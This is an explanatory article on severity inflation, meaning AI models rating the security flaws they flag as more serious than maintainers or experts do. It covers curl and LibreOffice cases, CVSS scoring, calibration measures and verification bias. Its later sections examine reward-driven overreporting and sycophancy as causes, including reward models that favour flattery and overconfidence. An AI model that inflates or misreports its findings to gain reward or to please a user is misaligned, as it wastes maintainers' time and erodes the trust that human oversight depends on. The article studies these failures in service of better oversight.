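# Severity inflation in AI-generated findings and its cost to human oversight

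## What severity inflation is

Severity inflation is the tendency of AI models to rate the problems they flag as more serious than informed reviewers do. Companies and volunteers now use models to look for faults in source code, documents and the behaviour of other models. A *finding* is a problem that a model flags and describes for someone to act on. Most findings carry a *severity*, an estimate of how much harm the problem would do if it is real, and people who cannot read every finding use severity to choose which to read first.

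A finding from 2026 shows how a severity label can go wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, found a memory error in Calc, the spreadsheet program of the free office suite LibreOffice. While Calc reads a formula, it tracks nesting in an array, and each opening bracket takes the next slot. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-XV1EVAMH · libreoffice*, the code never checked whether a slot remained, so a file with 513 opening brackets in one formula could overrun the array. The overrun was one element long, according to LibreOffice's notice of the fix, *CVE-2026-8357* (2026). Programmers call this a heap buffer overflow, and attackers have often used such errors to run their own code on a victim's machine.

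Claude rated the Calc error critical. Security engineers mostly associate that label with remote code execution, in which an attacker runs code on someone else's computer across a network. The curl project, which maintains a widely used tool for internet transfers, reserves its critical level for flaws that a remote attacker with no account can easily use to take over a system without any action by the user. The Calc error, by contrast, requires someone to open a doctored spreadsheet on their own machine, as Wiz's *CVE-2026-8357* describes, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-49267 · Document Foundation · Libreoffice* (2026) lists it as local and dependent on user action. The outside security firm that checked the finding for Anthropic rated it high. The bug was real and LibreOffice's own developers fixed it, but they rated it medium, two levels below Claude's rating.

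### Three faults that look alike in a queue

Severity inflation is easy to confuse with a failure of *validity*, where the flagged problem does not exist. A model can misread a function and report an overflow that a check a few lines earlier makes impossible, in which case there is no severity to rate. In its early bug searches, Anthropic handled validity and severity in separate steps. It first screened out invented bugs by concentrating on memory errors, because a crash is fairly easy to confirm. It then had Claude re-prioritize the remaining crashes, since many inputs that crash a program do no serious harm.

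Other reports describe a real bug correctly but wrongly call it a security problem. This is *scope mismatch*, where the project's rules do not count the bug as a vulnerability. curl publishes a long list of such cases, including small memory leaks, transfers that never end, flaws in its test code, and most crashes that a malicious server can cause. curl excludes these crashes because a malicious server can already stall a transfer or flood the user with data, so a crash gives the attacker little new. Similarly, someone with enough access to a computer to attack curl locally can probably already do worse things there.

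Scope mismatch and very low severity are hard to tell apart. In *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, describes a single tag that covers both reports with no security risk and reports whose risk falls below the project's lowest level. One bug of this sort made curl accept a certificate it should have refused, but only for web addresses whose host name begins with a dot, which the internet's naming system does not allow. The team fixed the bug in December 2025 and declined to give it an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The person who reported it appealed to MITRE, which settles such disputes, and MITRE sided with curl in June 2026.

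A single AI-generated report can mix all of this. In May 2026 the curl team received an analysis by Claude Mythos, a later Anthropic model, with five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After some hours of work, Stenberg and colleagues accepted one of them, at low severity, and judged another to be a plain bug. The other three described shortcomings already covered in curl's documentation. Stenberg called these false positives, though others might call them scope mismatches, since the behaviour does exist. Anthropic (2026) counts in roughly that way on its disclosure dashboard, where the "true positive rate" includes real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix because they lie outside the project's threat model, meaning the set of attacks the project tries to defend against. (A *maintainer* is a person responsible for a software project who receives and fixes reported problems.) The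 same finding can therefore count as a false positive in one tally and a true positive in another, and neither tally measures how accurate its severity rating was.

### Who rates severity, and on what scale

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) distinguishes three severity ratings for a finding: the one Claude assigns on first analysis, the one an outside firm assigns on review, and the one the maintainer gives, typically in a published advisory. The *reference rating* is whichever one the model's rating is compared against. Severity inflation means that a model's ratings are systematically higher than the reference ratings. Researchers establish this by comparing the two over many findings, so the Calc case alone cannot show it.

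Whether a severity rating counts as inflated depends on whose rating it is compared with, because people disagree too. In Anthropic's *ANT-2026-87DJGDRB · wolfssl/wolfssl*, a finding in the cryptographic library wolfSSL, Claude and the outside firm both rated the severity high, and the maintainer rated it low. Claude's rating was therefore two levels too high if the maintainer's is the reference, but not if the firm's is. The raters may not have used the same standard. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, points out that Anthropic publishes the three ratings without the measurements behind them.

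Most raters use four severity levels. Many derive the level from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which produces a score from 0 to 10. The table shows the score bands from CERT/CC's *CVSS Qualitative Severity Rating Scale* alongside curl's definitions. The curl team does not convert between the two.

| Level | CVSS score | What curl means by the level |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1–3.9 | Truly hard or unlikely to exploit, for instance because it needs rare options or exact timing |
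| Medium | 4.0–6.9 | Less hard to exploit, but something else usually has to happen before it becomes serious |
| High | 7.0–8.9 | Serious in itself, with real-world impact, and not hard to exploit |
| Critical | 9.0–10.0 | A remote attacker with no account can easily take over a system in a common configuration |

To get a CVSS score, an analyst answers a fixed set of questions. Some concern the conditions of an attack: whether it works over a network or only locally, how complex it is, what privileges the attacker needs, and whether a user has to do something. Others concern impact, meaning the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. In version 3 of the standard each answer has a numerical weight. For a flaw whose damage stays within the vulnerable component, the score is the sum of two parts, rounded up to one decimal place:

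- impact = 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)), where C, I and A are the weights for the three losses
- exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × complexity × privileges × user interaction

Two overflows show that attack conditions alone can change a bug's severity level. Tenable's *CVE-2026-5448* (2026) covers a bug in wolfSSL that scores 9.8, critical, under version 3. It is rated as a simple network attack that needs no privileges or user action and causes a high loss on all three counts. OSV's *CVE-2026-5405* (2026) covers a bug in the network analyser Wireshark with the same three impact ratings, but the attack is local and a user has to act, so it scores 7.8, high. Impact contributes about 5.9 points to both scores, while exploitability contributes 3.9 for wolfSSL and 1.8 for Wireshark. A rater who judged the worst possible damage from the Wireshark bug correctly, but overlooked that the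 attack is local and needs a user to act, would rate it a full level too high. The Calc error also scores below critical, with 7.8 under version 3.1 according to Wiz, and 5.4 from Wiz and 6.9 from Positive Technologies under version 4, both medium.

CVSS does not guarantee agreement, however. Tenable lists the wolfSSL bug at 9.8 under version 3 and at 2.3, which is low, under version 4. The formula changed between versions, but the inputs also differed. Whoever scored the bug under version 4 entered an attacker on a neighbouring network, no loss of confidentiality or integrity, and only a small loss of availability. The bug affects only programs that call two particular functions directly.

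Disagreements like this are why the curl project stopped using CVSS. In *CVSS is dead to us*, Stenberg (2025) objects that CVSS's questions omit much of what determines the danger in practice, such as how few people use the affected option or platform, and that network software tends to score high almost regardless of these factors. He also objects to who does the scoring. In late 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which adds scores to CVE entries that lack them, gave a score of 9.1 (critical) to a curl bug that the curl team had rated low. Stenberg asked CISA to lower the score to 5.3 or lower, having obtained 5.3 from the calculator himself. CISA changed it to 3.4 within ninety minutes, without explanation.

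Readers who commented on Stenberg's post replied that his quarrel was with CISA. They argued that the basic CVSS score is only a starting point, which organisations are supposed to adjust to their own circumstances. That is a fair defence of the formula, but in Stenberg's account the 9.1 came from people who had to score many entries for software they did not know well. A model assessing a project for the first time may be in much the same position.

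The alternative is to use judgement. When Stenberg (2022), in *Severity levels*, first proposed written definitions for curl's four levels, he called them "fairly vague" and doubted that he could make them very specific. The definitions let the team weigh everything it knows. In September 2026 Anthropic reported a flaw that let a malicious server run code on a machine using curl. Although this was literally remote code execution, the team rated it high, not critical. Stenberg explains that the victim has to upload roughly 135 kilobytes to the attacker's server, and the program's memory has to fall into a pattern that varies between Linux distributions and applications. An attempt would most likely cause a crash.

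Tools that review code changes before a team accepts them often label problems by priority instead of severity, for example from P0 for the most urgent to P3 for the least. Priority means how soon to act, which depends on more than harm. A spelling mistake on a page that goes live in an hour may be urgent without being severe. Still, a developer reads a P0 label much like a critical one, as a reason to stop and look at the problem immediately.

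### Severity and confidence

A model's *confidence* is its estimate of how likely a finding is to be real. Severity is the harm the problem would cause if it is real. Suppose a model estimates a 10% chance that a login check can fail, and a failure would let anyone become an administrator. An accurate report would give the severity as critical and the confidence as 10%. If the model averages the two into a "medium" rating, it hides information the reviewer needs. If it reports only "critical", the reviewer will probably assume the problem is confirmed.

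A report can be right that a flaw exists and wrong about its severity, or the reverse. The Calc finding was right that the error existed but, by the maintainer's standard, wrong about how bad it was. In the reverse case, a model reports that a function lacks a length check and rates the flaw as high severity. That rating would be correct if the check were missing, but the check is there. The five findings sent to curl contained errors of both kinds, since "confirmed" is a statement of confidence and "vulnerability" is a claim about harm.

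Claude can rate a finding as severe even when the evidence is thin. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-YN5QG0SH · libreoffice* describes another crash in LibreOffice. The memory-checking tools had printed no report, so the log did not show the type of crash or which function had failed. Claude rated the crash critical, and the maintainer later rated it medium. By contrast, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-GSDN3H7W · opensc* describes an overflow in the smart-card software OpenSC that Claude, the outside firm and the maintainer all rated low. Claude found it by reading the code, and nobody had yet reproduced it when Anthropic wrote the report.

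### Checking more findings than people can read

In *triage*, the first human check of a finding, people decide whether it is real, how serious it is and who handles it. For many of Claude's findings, an outside security firm reproduces the problem, rates it and writes the report that goes to the maintainer. Anthropic calls human triage and review the "rate limiting step". By November 2, 2026, the firms had reviewed 6,376 of 37,966 candidates. Much of what happens next depends on severity. Anthropic prioritizes critical and high findings, and under its disclosure policy it aims to publish details of these after 30 days if they are still unpatched, and of all other unpatched findings after 45. At curl, high and critical reports stay private and may bring a release forward, while the team handles low and medium ones in public. A label one level too high can therefore shorten a deadline or disrupt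 a release schedule, unless someone corrects it first.

*Alert fatigue* is the decline in attention and response that follows many alerts of little value. A reviewer who has opened twenty critical findings and found a minor bug each time has good reason to open the next one more slowly, even though that one may really be critical. Twenty real but trivial bugs have the same effect as twenty invented ones. People may also act just to make the alerts stop. Stenberg describes security scanners that raise an alarm whenever a program on a computer has a known flaw above a certain CVSS score, and users who delete parts of their operating system to silence them.

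The same problem arises outside software security in *scalable oversight*, the search for methods that let people supervise AI work too large or difficult for them to check unaided. One method gives the human judge an *AI critic*, a model that points out flaws in another model's output, so the judge can read a list of criticisms instead of the whole work. This saves time only if the list shows which criticisms matter. If the critic calls every quibble serious, the judge has to check every criticism or risk missing an important one.

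Models already produce findings faster than people can check them. How much reviewers lose when they cannot trust the severity ratings depends on whether the error is consistent. If a model rates everything exactly one level too high, reviewers may lose fairly little, because they can learn to subtract a level, except at the top of the scale, where high and critical problems get the same label. They lose more if the error varies from one finding to the next, because the ratings then no longer put the findings in the right order, and no fixed correction will restore that order.

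## How severity calibration is measured

*Severity calibration is* the degree to which a model's severity ratings match reference ratings at every level, without a systematic bias toward higher or lower ratings. Researchers compare the two sets of ratings across many findings and count how often each combination occurs, which lets them distinguish consistent errors from erratic ones. Most of the usual measures capture either agreement or bias, but not both.

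In a hypothetical evaluation, a model rates 200 findings on three severity levels, and expert reviewers then rate all of them without seeing the model's ratings.

| Model's rating | Reference high | Reference medium | Reference low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| Medium | 6 | 39 | 15 | 60 |
| Low | 0 | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 66 | 73 | 61 | 200 |

Let m be the model's level for a finding and r the reference level, with low = 1, medium = 2 and high = 3. Five measures come straight from the table:

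- Exact agreement is the share of findings with m = r. Here it is (60 + 39 + 36) / 200 = 67.5%.
- Agreement within one level is the share with |m − r| ≤ 1, here 190 / 200 = 95%.
- Mean signed error is the average of m − r. The model is one level too high 45 times, two levels too high 10 times and one level too low 10 times, so the error is (45 + 20 − 10) / 200 = +0.275 levels.
- The *downgrade rate* is the share of findings given a certain model rating whose reference rating is lower. It is 40% for "high" and 25% for "medium".
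- The upgrade rate is the share whose reference rating is higher. It is 10% for "medium" and 10% for "low".

### Agreement and lean

Exact agreement and agreement within one level don't show whether a model overrates or underrates severity. Of the 55 findings that are off by exactly one level, 45 are too high and only 10 are too low. Swapping the rows and columns gives a model that underrates just as much. Its exact agreement is still 67.5% and its agreement within one level is still 95%, but the mean signed error changes from +0.275 to −0.275. On a three-level scale, a model that always answers "medium" scores 100% for agreement within one level, because it is never more than one level off.

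In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors graded the strength of security controls from 0 to 3 in 30 instances. Their grades matched exactly in 60.0% of instances and were within one level of each other in 96.7%. The second figure would be the same if one assessor had been stricter in every disputed case, yet the paper takes it as a sign that the assessors did not interpret the grading rules in systematically different ways.

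Mean signed error has the opposite weakness. It equals the model's average level (2.3) minus the average reference level (2.025), so randomly shuffling the model's ratings among the findings would leave it at +0.275. It also treats the step from low to medium as equal to the step from medium to high. If the 200 findings were a random draw from a much larger set, the 95% interval for the mean signed error would run from about +0.19 to +0.36.

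When both the model and the reference assessment give CVSS scores, researchers can measure in points how far the model's scores lean high or low. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) compared eight models' scores for 240 reports from Huntr, a platform that pays people for reporting flaws, with the scores that the vendor and the reporter had agreed on. Across 30 combinations of model and prompt, the share of reports scored too high ranged from 45% to 91%, and the share scored too low from 7% to 48%. An overestimation rate means little without the underestimation rate, because a model that scores 45% of reports too high and 48% too low has no obvious lean.

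Exact agreement also needs a baseline. "Medium" was the right level for 39% of the Huntr reports, so a program that always answered "medium" would agree 39% of the time. The best combination of model and prompt agreed 49.6% of the time. The margin was smaller in *From Description to Score* (2025), where 83% of vulnerabilities had the same correct answer to CVSS's question about attack complexity. GPT-5, the best model on that question, improved on always giving that answer by less than 1%.

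### Agreement beyond chance

*Weighted kappa* builds the baseline into the measure. *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa* (2015) gives the standard formula:

κ = 1 − (sum of w × o) / (sum of w × e)

Both sums run over every cell of the table. In each cell, o is the observed count and e is the count expected if the two sets of ratings were unrelated, which is the row total times the column total, divided by the number of findings. The penalty w is the number of levels between the two ratings with linear weights, or the square of that number with quadratic weights, so it is zero where the ratings match. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

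In the example, the model rates 10 findings "high" that the reference rates low, whereas chance alone would produce 100 × 61 / 200 = 30.5. With linear weights, the observed penalties total 75 and the penalties expected by chance total 176.6, so kappa is 0.58. Kappa is 0.64 with quadratic weights and 0.51 if every disagreement counts equally.

None of these is the correct value. *Analysis of the weighted kappa and its maximum with Markov moves* (2020) explains that the linear version is a weighted average of the kappas you get by splitting the scale in two at each boundary. In the example, those kappas are 0.54 for high against everything else and 0.62 for low against everything else, so this model has more trouble at the top boundary, where reviewers most need it to be right. Quadratic weights penalize large misses more and small ones less, which tends to raise the score of a rater who is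 often one level off.

Kappa can also be unstable. In *Beyond Training* (2026), two raters graded seven mechanisms for governing AI systems on a four-point scale. Kappa was 0.53 unweighted, 0.63 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights, and changing one rating would have moved the quadratic figure by about 0.13. *Beyond Training* also notes that kappa is erratic when most ratings fall in one level, as they may when a model rates nearly everything "high". Like plain agreement, kappa stays the same if the two raters' scores are swapped, so it doesn't show whether a model tends to overrate or underrate severity.

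### Models that give probabilities

A model need not commit itself to one level. It can report, say, a 25% chance that a finding is low and a 75% chance that it is medium. The *ranked probability score* grades such answers, and lower is better. For K levels in order from low to high,

RPS = [(P₁ − Y₁)² + … + (Pₖ₋₁ − Yₖ₋₁)²] / (K − 1), with k = K

where each P is the probability the model gives to that level or any below it, and each Y is 1 if the reference rating is at that level or below and 0 otherwise. A study averages the score over all findings.

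Galdran (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers*, makes a comparison that also applies to severity ratings. Suppose the reference rating is low. One model gives 25% to low and 75% to medium, while another gives 25% to low and 75% to high. The first has a ranked probability score of 0.28 and the second 0.56, because the second model's misplaced probability is further from the reference rating. The Brier score, a common measure that adds up squared errors level by level, gives both models the same score.

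The ranked probability score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a model gets the best score on average by reporting its actual probabilities. This also makes the score a candidate for use in training. However, it can give a worse score to a forecast that puts more probability on the right answer. If the reference is medium, a forecast of 30% low, 40% medium and 30% high scores 0.09, while 45%, 50% and 5% scores 0.1025, which is worse. Galdran proposes a variant that reverses this order but is not proper. Under the variant, a model that assigns equal probability to the three levels would, on average, receive a smaller penalty for claiming to be certain of medium (0.17) than for reporting its actual probabilities (0.20).

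The ranked probability score does not show whether ratings lean high or low either. Researchers can check this by comparing the average level implied by the probabilities with the average reference level. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) applies the same approach to models' confidence that their own code is secure. It reports the usual calibration error, which ignores direction, along with the average of confidence minus outcome, which is positive when models are overconfident on average.

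### The selection trap

All of these measures assume that someone has checked findings at every level. In practice, reviewers start with the findings a model rates highest, which makes the ratings look inflated even when they aren't. The errors in this second invented table are symmetrical.

| Model's rating | Reference high | Reference medium | Reference low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
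| Medium | 20 | 60 | 20 | 100 |
| Low | 0 | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The model rates 40 findings too high and 40 too low, so its mean signed error is zero. But a team that checks only the "high" group will downgrade 20% of those findings and upgrade none, because a finding at the top of the scale can't be raised. A team that checked only the "low" group would conclude that the same model underrates severity.

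The 20% is still useful to people who read only "high" findings, because it is the share of those findings that turn out to be less severe than labeled. But it isn't evidence that the model tends to inflate severity. A downgrade rate for critical findings, taken alone, is not enough to distinguish a model that inflates severity from one that errs equally in both directions.

Medical researchers call a closely related problem *verification bias*. Doctors often give the definitive test only to patients whose first test was positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* uses the example of prostate cancer, where men get a biopsy only if a blood marker exceeds a threshold, so little is known about cancer in men below it. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, verifying only the positives overstates a test's ability to detect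 disease and understates its ability to identify healthy people.

Checking more findings does not correct a bias in how they were selected. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) simulated an evaluation in which graders were somewhat more likely to see AI responses that users had rejected. The resulting bias persisted as the number of graded responses grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

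The remedy is to draw a random sample from every severity level, including the lowest, and weight each level's result by the number of findings in it. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) does this when checking suspected duplicate faces in image collections. Its reviewers inspected samples from six score bands, with extra cases from the two bands closest to the cut-off, and the paper weighted each band's result by the number of cases in it. The reviewers saw the images in random order, without the score or the band. Severity studies would benefit from the same precautions, because reviewers who see the word "critical" may find it hard to ignore.

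Suppose reviewers check 20 findings per level from the first table. If the samples are typical, the mean signed errors are +0.5 for "high", +0.15 for "medium" and −0.1 for "low". The plain average of these, +0.18, is wrong because it gives the levels equal weight, even though "high" findings are more common than the others. Weighting each level by its number of findings gives (100 × 0.5 + 60 × 0.15 − 40 × 0.1) / 200 = +0.275, so 60 checks produce the same result as checking all 200 findings.

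Statistical correction can adjust for checking some severity ratings more often than others, but only if some findings at each rating are checked. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) describes a standard method that divides each checked case by its estimated probability of being checked. If nobody ever checks "low" findings, that probability is zero and the method has no "low" cases to use. A small sample of "low" findings can also miss errors. If 2% of a model's "low" findings should have been rated "high", a sample of 20 would include none of them about two-thirds of the time.

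Invented findings also complicate measurement because a problem that does not exist has no severity. If reviewers of the first table had rejected 20 further "high" findings as unreal, the mean signed error would be +0.275 with those findings left out and +0.52 with them counted as level zero. Most of the higher figure would come from the invalid findings. It is cleaner to report the share of invalid findings separately and calculate severity measures on the rest.

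### Disagreement among human raters

The discussion so far has treated the reference ratings as correct, but people who rate severity are often inconsistent. The most detailed evidence comes from *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed 196 people who had been using CVSS at work for 6.5 years on average. Each participant scored four vulnerabilities from written descriptions. The study focused on three CVSS questions: where an attack comes from, whether it requires a user to act, and whether the damage crosses into another component's area of authority, which CVSS calls scope.

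For a flaw in Google Chrome, about 70% of participants classified the attack as network and 30% as local. For a flaw in Adobe Acrobat, about 60% chose local and 40% network. Another flaw let an attacker store malicious code on a web page, where it would run in the browser of anyone who visited. CVSS's official examples count visiting the page as user interaction, and 58% of participants agreed. On scope, participants split roughly 60 to 40 for each of the five vulnerabilities tested.

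Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of their vulnerabilities again, and 68% of them gave at least one a different severity level. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 67 stayed the same, 24 went down and 27 went up. Because these participants matched their own earlier ratings only 57% of the time, it is unreasonable to expect a model to match them 90% of the time. But their ratings went up about as often as down. Such noise lowers exact agreement without shifting the average rating much, so it is a poor explanation for a large positive mean signed error.

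The study probably overstates everyday disagreement, because Wunder and colleagues picked questions that experts had described as troublesome. Two of the four vulnerabilities in the follow-up were also minor weaknesses that some participants did not think CVSS should cover. More experienced participants were not more accurate, but those who consulted the CVSS documents while scoring did better. About 30% of participants had never read the documents.

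Later work shows that people can agree closely under favourable conditions. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight participants rated threats to a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, using the questions from CVSS version 4 and ten further factors. Across 25 threats, the answers from pairs of raters gave the same severity band 92% of the time. The raters all used the same rubric and practised on two examples first, and the researchers derived the bands from their answers instead of asking them to choose. The 92% figure is not corrected for chance, so part of the agreement may reflect most threats falling into a few bands.

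In practice, severity scores for the same vulnerability often differ. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, compared the scores in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) with those from the organisations that issue CVE entries, such as software vendors. The scores differed for 26,931 of 43,997 vulnerabilities, or 61%. Ratings from the same organisation were also inconsistent. Of 159 groups of Microsoft entries with identical descriptions, weakness types and products, 75 contained conflicting ratings.

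Agreement seems to have improved since early 2025. Before then, 48% of the issuing organisations typically differed from the NVD on at least one CVSS question, and afterwards 16% did. But this comparison counts a missing NVD score as agreement, and the NVD has had a backlog since 2024, so some of the apparent improvement may come from vulnerabilities the NVD hasn't scored.

### Choosing a reference

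Outside experts can reproduce a flaw and apply the same standard across many projects, which makes their ratings comparable. But they usually know less about how people use the software, so their ratings depend heavily on how they handle missing information. NVD analysts told Zhang and colleagues that they may have to assume the worst case when a description leaves something out. A model that also rates for the worst case will match their ratings, so the comparison will not reveal its inflation.

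The regression in that study suggests the same thing, though the study interprets it differently. It reports that, where scores conflict, vendors score about 1.2 points above the NVD and security researchers about 1.1 points below. Those figures are coefficients, and the regression also has a constant of −1.5. Adding the constant to each coefficient puts vendors about 0.3 points below the NVD and researchers about 2.6 points below.

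Maintainers know which options people use and what their project promises to protect against, so they are sometimes right to rate a finding lower than a model does, for instance when a default protection makes the attack harder. But they also have to fix what they rate, and a run of critical advisories is bad publicity, so they have some reason to rate low. Using their ratings as the standard therefore favours models that rate cautiously and makes other models' ratings look inflated.

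Bounty platforms have the opposite bias, because a higher severity often means a larger payment. Feng and colleagues compared the Huntr and NVD scores for four reports and found that three differed. For a missing password check, Huntr's agreed score was 8.1 and the NVD's was 3.5. A model that gave it a 6 would have inflated the severity by the NVD's standard and deflated it by Huntr's. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (2026) observes that high accuracy against any one set of labels mostly shows that a model can learn the scoring pattern, not that it judges severity better than a human analyst.

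Severity ratings can also be checked against later exploitation, which doesn't depend on a rater's judgment but does depend on how many people run the software, whether attackers noticed the flaw, and how quickly users installed the fix. A correct "critical" label may prompt everyone to update and so prevent the attacks that would have confirmed it. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, found evidence of exploitation for 3,690 vulnerabilities in a system holding 418,263 CVE records, less than 1%. If a "high" rating were correct only when the flaw was known to have been exploited, nearly every such rating would count as inflated. Where the evidence came after disclosure, the median delay was 298 days, and most of the dates record when a catalogue listed the flaw, not when attacks began.

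Records of which vulnerabilities attackers exploited are more useful for checking whether severity ratings are in the right order than whether they are too high or too low overall. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) examined 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities and found that CVSS tended to give higher scores to those that attackers later exploited. A model's ratings should show the same tendency, whatever their average.

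AI severity ratings that are higher than those of both experts and maintainers are better evidence of inflation than ratings that are higher than maintainers' alone. However, public data for comparing ratings with both groups are getting scarcer. In April, NIST, the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), announced that it would no longer routinely add its own severity score when the organisation submitting a vulnerability had already supplied one (NIST, 2026). Submissions had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and its analysts could not keep up.

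## Explanations of why models overrate what they flag

Models overrate severity even when someone else found the problem. The models in Feng and colleagues' study only scored bounty reports that outside researchers had written. In *Prompting the Priorities*, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025) gave four models 384 published vulnerabilities and a framework that sorts flaws by how urgently an organisation should act. All four chose an action that was too urgent more often than one that was not urgent enough. For three of them, the overly urgent answers outnumbered the correct ones. These were small or older models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, but the result means that searching for bugs can't be the whole explanation.

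There are five main candidates, and several could be true at once.

### Reward for finding

Suppose a model gains h points for each real flaw it reports and loses c points for each false one. If p is the probability that a flaw is real, reporting it raises the model's expected score when p × h is greater than (1 − p) × c, or equivalently when p is greater than c / (h + c). If the penalty for a false report is a tenth of the reward for a real one, the model does best by reporting anything with more than a 9% chance of being real. If there is no penalty, it should report everything. The calculation leaves out the time a maintainer spends reading reports unless someone includes it.

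This explains why a model might report too much, but not why its labels would be too high. The reward would explain that only if it depended on the label. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) uses a score to compare bug-hunting models, giving 5 points for a critical finding and 2 for a low one, based on severities that models assigned. The paper uses the score only for comparison, but a model trained on it would get two and a half times as much reward for the same bug if it were labelled critical instead of low.

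According to the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), most rewards for training models on software come from running code. Running code can confirm that an input crashes a program, but it can't show how much the crash matters. Training on these rewards might therefore teach a model to judge accurately whether a bug is real without correcting its severity ratings. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes bias under automatically checked rewards as a specification failure, because the check doesn't separate good outcomes from bad ones.

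If this explanation is right, training models to find bugs should increase severity inflation, and penalizing overstated severity labels during training should reduce it. Models should also overrate their own findings more than findings reported by someone else.

A weaker version of this explanation is that models overrate findings because the prompt asks for problems and mentions no downside to reporting them. Galea Curmi and Wilde had each model recheck its own findings in a separate session. The models explicitly rejected 1,232 reports, 680 of which were judged real in a later review. Many were duplicates of findings the model had kept. Counting each flaw once per run, the models still rejected 455 real findings and kept 3,979. So models do drop some findings when the task changes, which fits the prompt explanation better than a fixed habit learned in training. The experiment tested whether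 findings were valid, though, and a model could drop weak findings and still overrate the rest.

### Sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to say what its user or grader seems to want. A developer who types "find the serious vulnerabilities in this file" implies that the file has some. A sycophantic model might then rate whatever it finds as serious.

Researchers mostly trace sycophancy to preference training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers, and developers train a *reward model* to predict those choices. They then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to choose answers that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement highly, so the assistant learns to agree.

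The early evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues (2023), who found sycophancy in all five leading assistants they tested, according to *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026). *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that, in the same study, matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors of which answer people chose.

Shapira and colleagues worked out when training makes this worse. In their idealized version of RLHF, the probability of each answer after training is proportional to

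old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Applied to an invented severity example, suppose a model is equally likely to call a bug "critical" or "medium", and the reward model scores "critical" half a point higher. With β = 1, the probability of "critical" rises from 50% to 62%, and with β = 4 it rises to 88%. If the model had given "critical" only a 1% chance to begin with, the stronger push would raise that to just 7%. Preference training therefore has most room to inflate a rating when the model is unsure of it.

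Shapira and colleagues then measured how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or doubts a right one, and generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses got the higher average reward. When the researchers selected the highest-reward answer from increasingly large batches, sycophancy rose on those prompts but fell on the others, making many answers more truthful.

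Reward models can favour impressive answers as well as agreeable ones. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as flattery, jargon or vagueness. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with most human judges on more than half of the pairs. The training data leaned only slightly towards jargon, with people choosing the answer that had it 54.4% of the time when the other didn't. *Reward Bias Substitution* lists overconfidence and invented supporting details among the other things reward models favour. These are arguably closer to severity inflation than agreement is, because both would make a minor bug look worse in a report.

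Two results cast doubt on Shapira and colleagues' suggestion that feedback from written rules or other models might avoid copying human biases. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, people preferred the flattering answer about half the time, while general-purpose models acting as judges preferred it 75–85% of the time. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to the preferences of Google's Gemma model as it judged answers by Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Those principles discourage sycophancy, but the reward model still gave it a positive weight.

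None of these experiments measured severity ratings, so extending their findings about agreement to severity is an inference. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found that the wording of a task changes how readily models flag code, but it left sycophancy out of its tests because sycophancy requires the user to state a belief. Shapira and colleagues use a broader definition that includes beliefs implied by how someone asks a question. Work on "code smells" (signs of poor design) offers a closer parallel. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), models in that work accepted false premises in the prompt unless the prompt asked them to reason from evidence first.

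If sycophancy explains inflated severity ratings, a model should rate the same finding higher when the user asks for serious bugs than when the user asks for a neutral assessment, and lower when the user expects nothing serious. The comparison has to use the same finding because a model asked for serious bugs should leave out mild ones anyway. If ratings did not change with the wording, sycophancy would be a poor explanation.

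### Missing context

How much harm a bug can do often depends on facts that aren't in the code a model is reading. That code might include a function that copies data without checking its length, but not the earlier function that limits the length or the default settings that keep the copying function from running. CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) gives the example of software that only someone with root access can run. That person already has full control of the machine, so letting them take privileged actions isn't a vulnerability.

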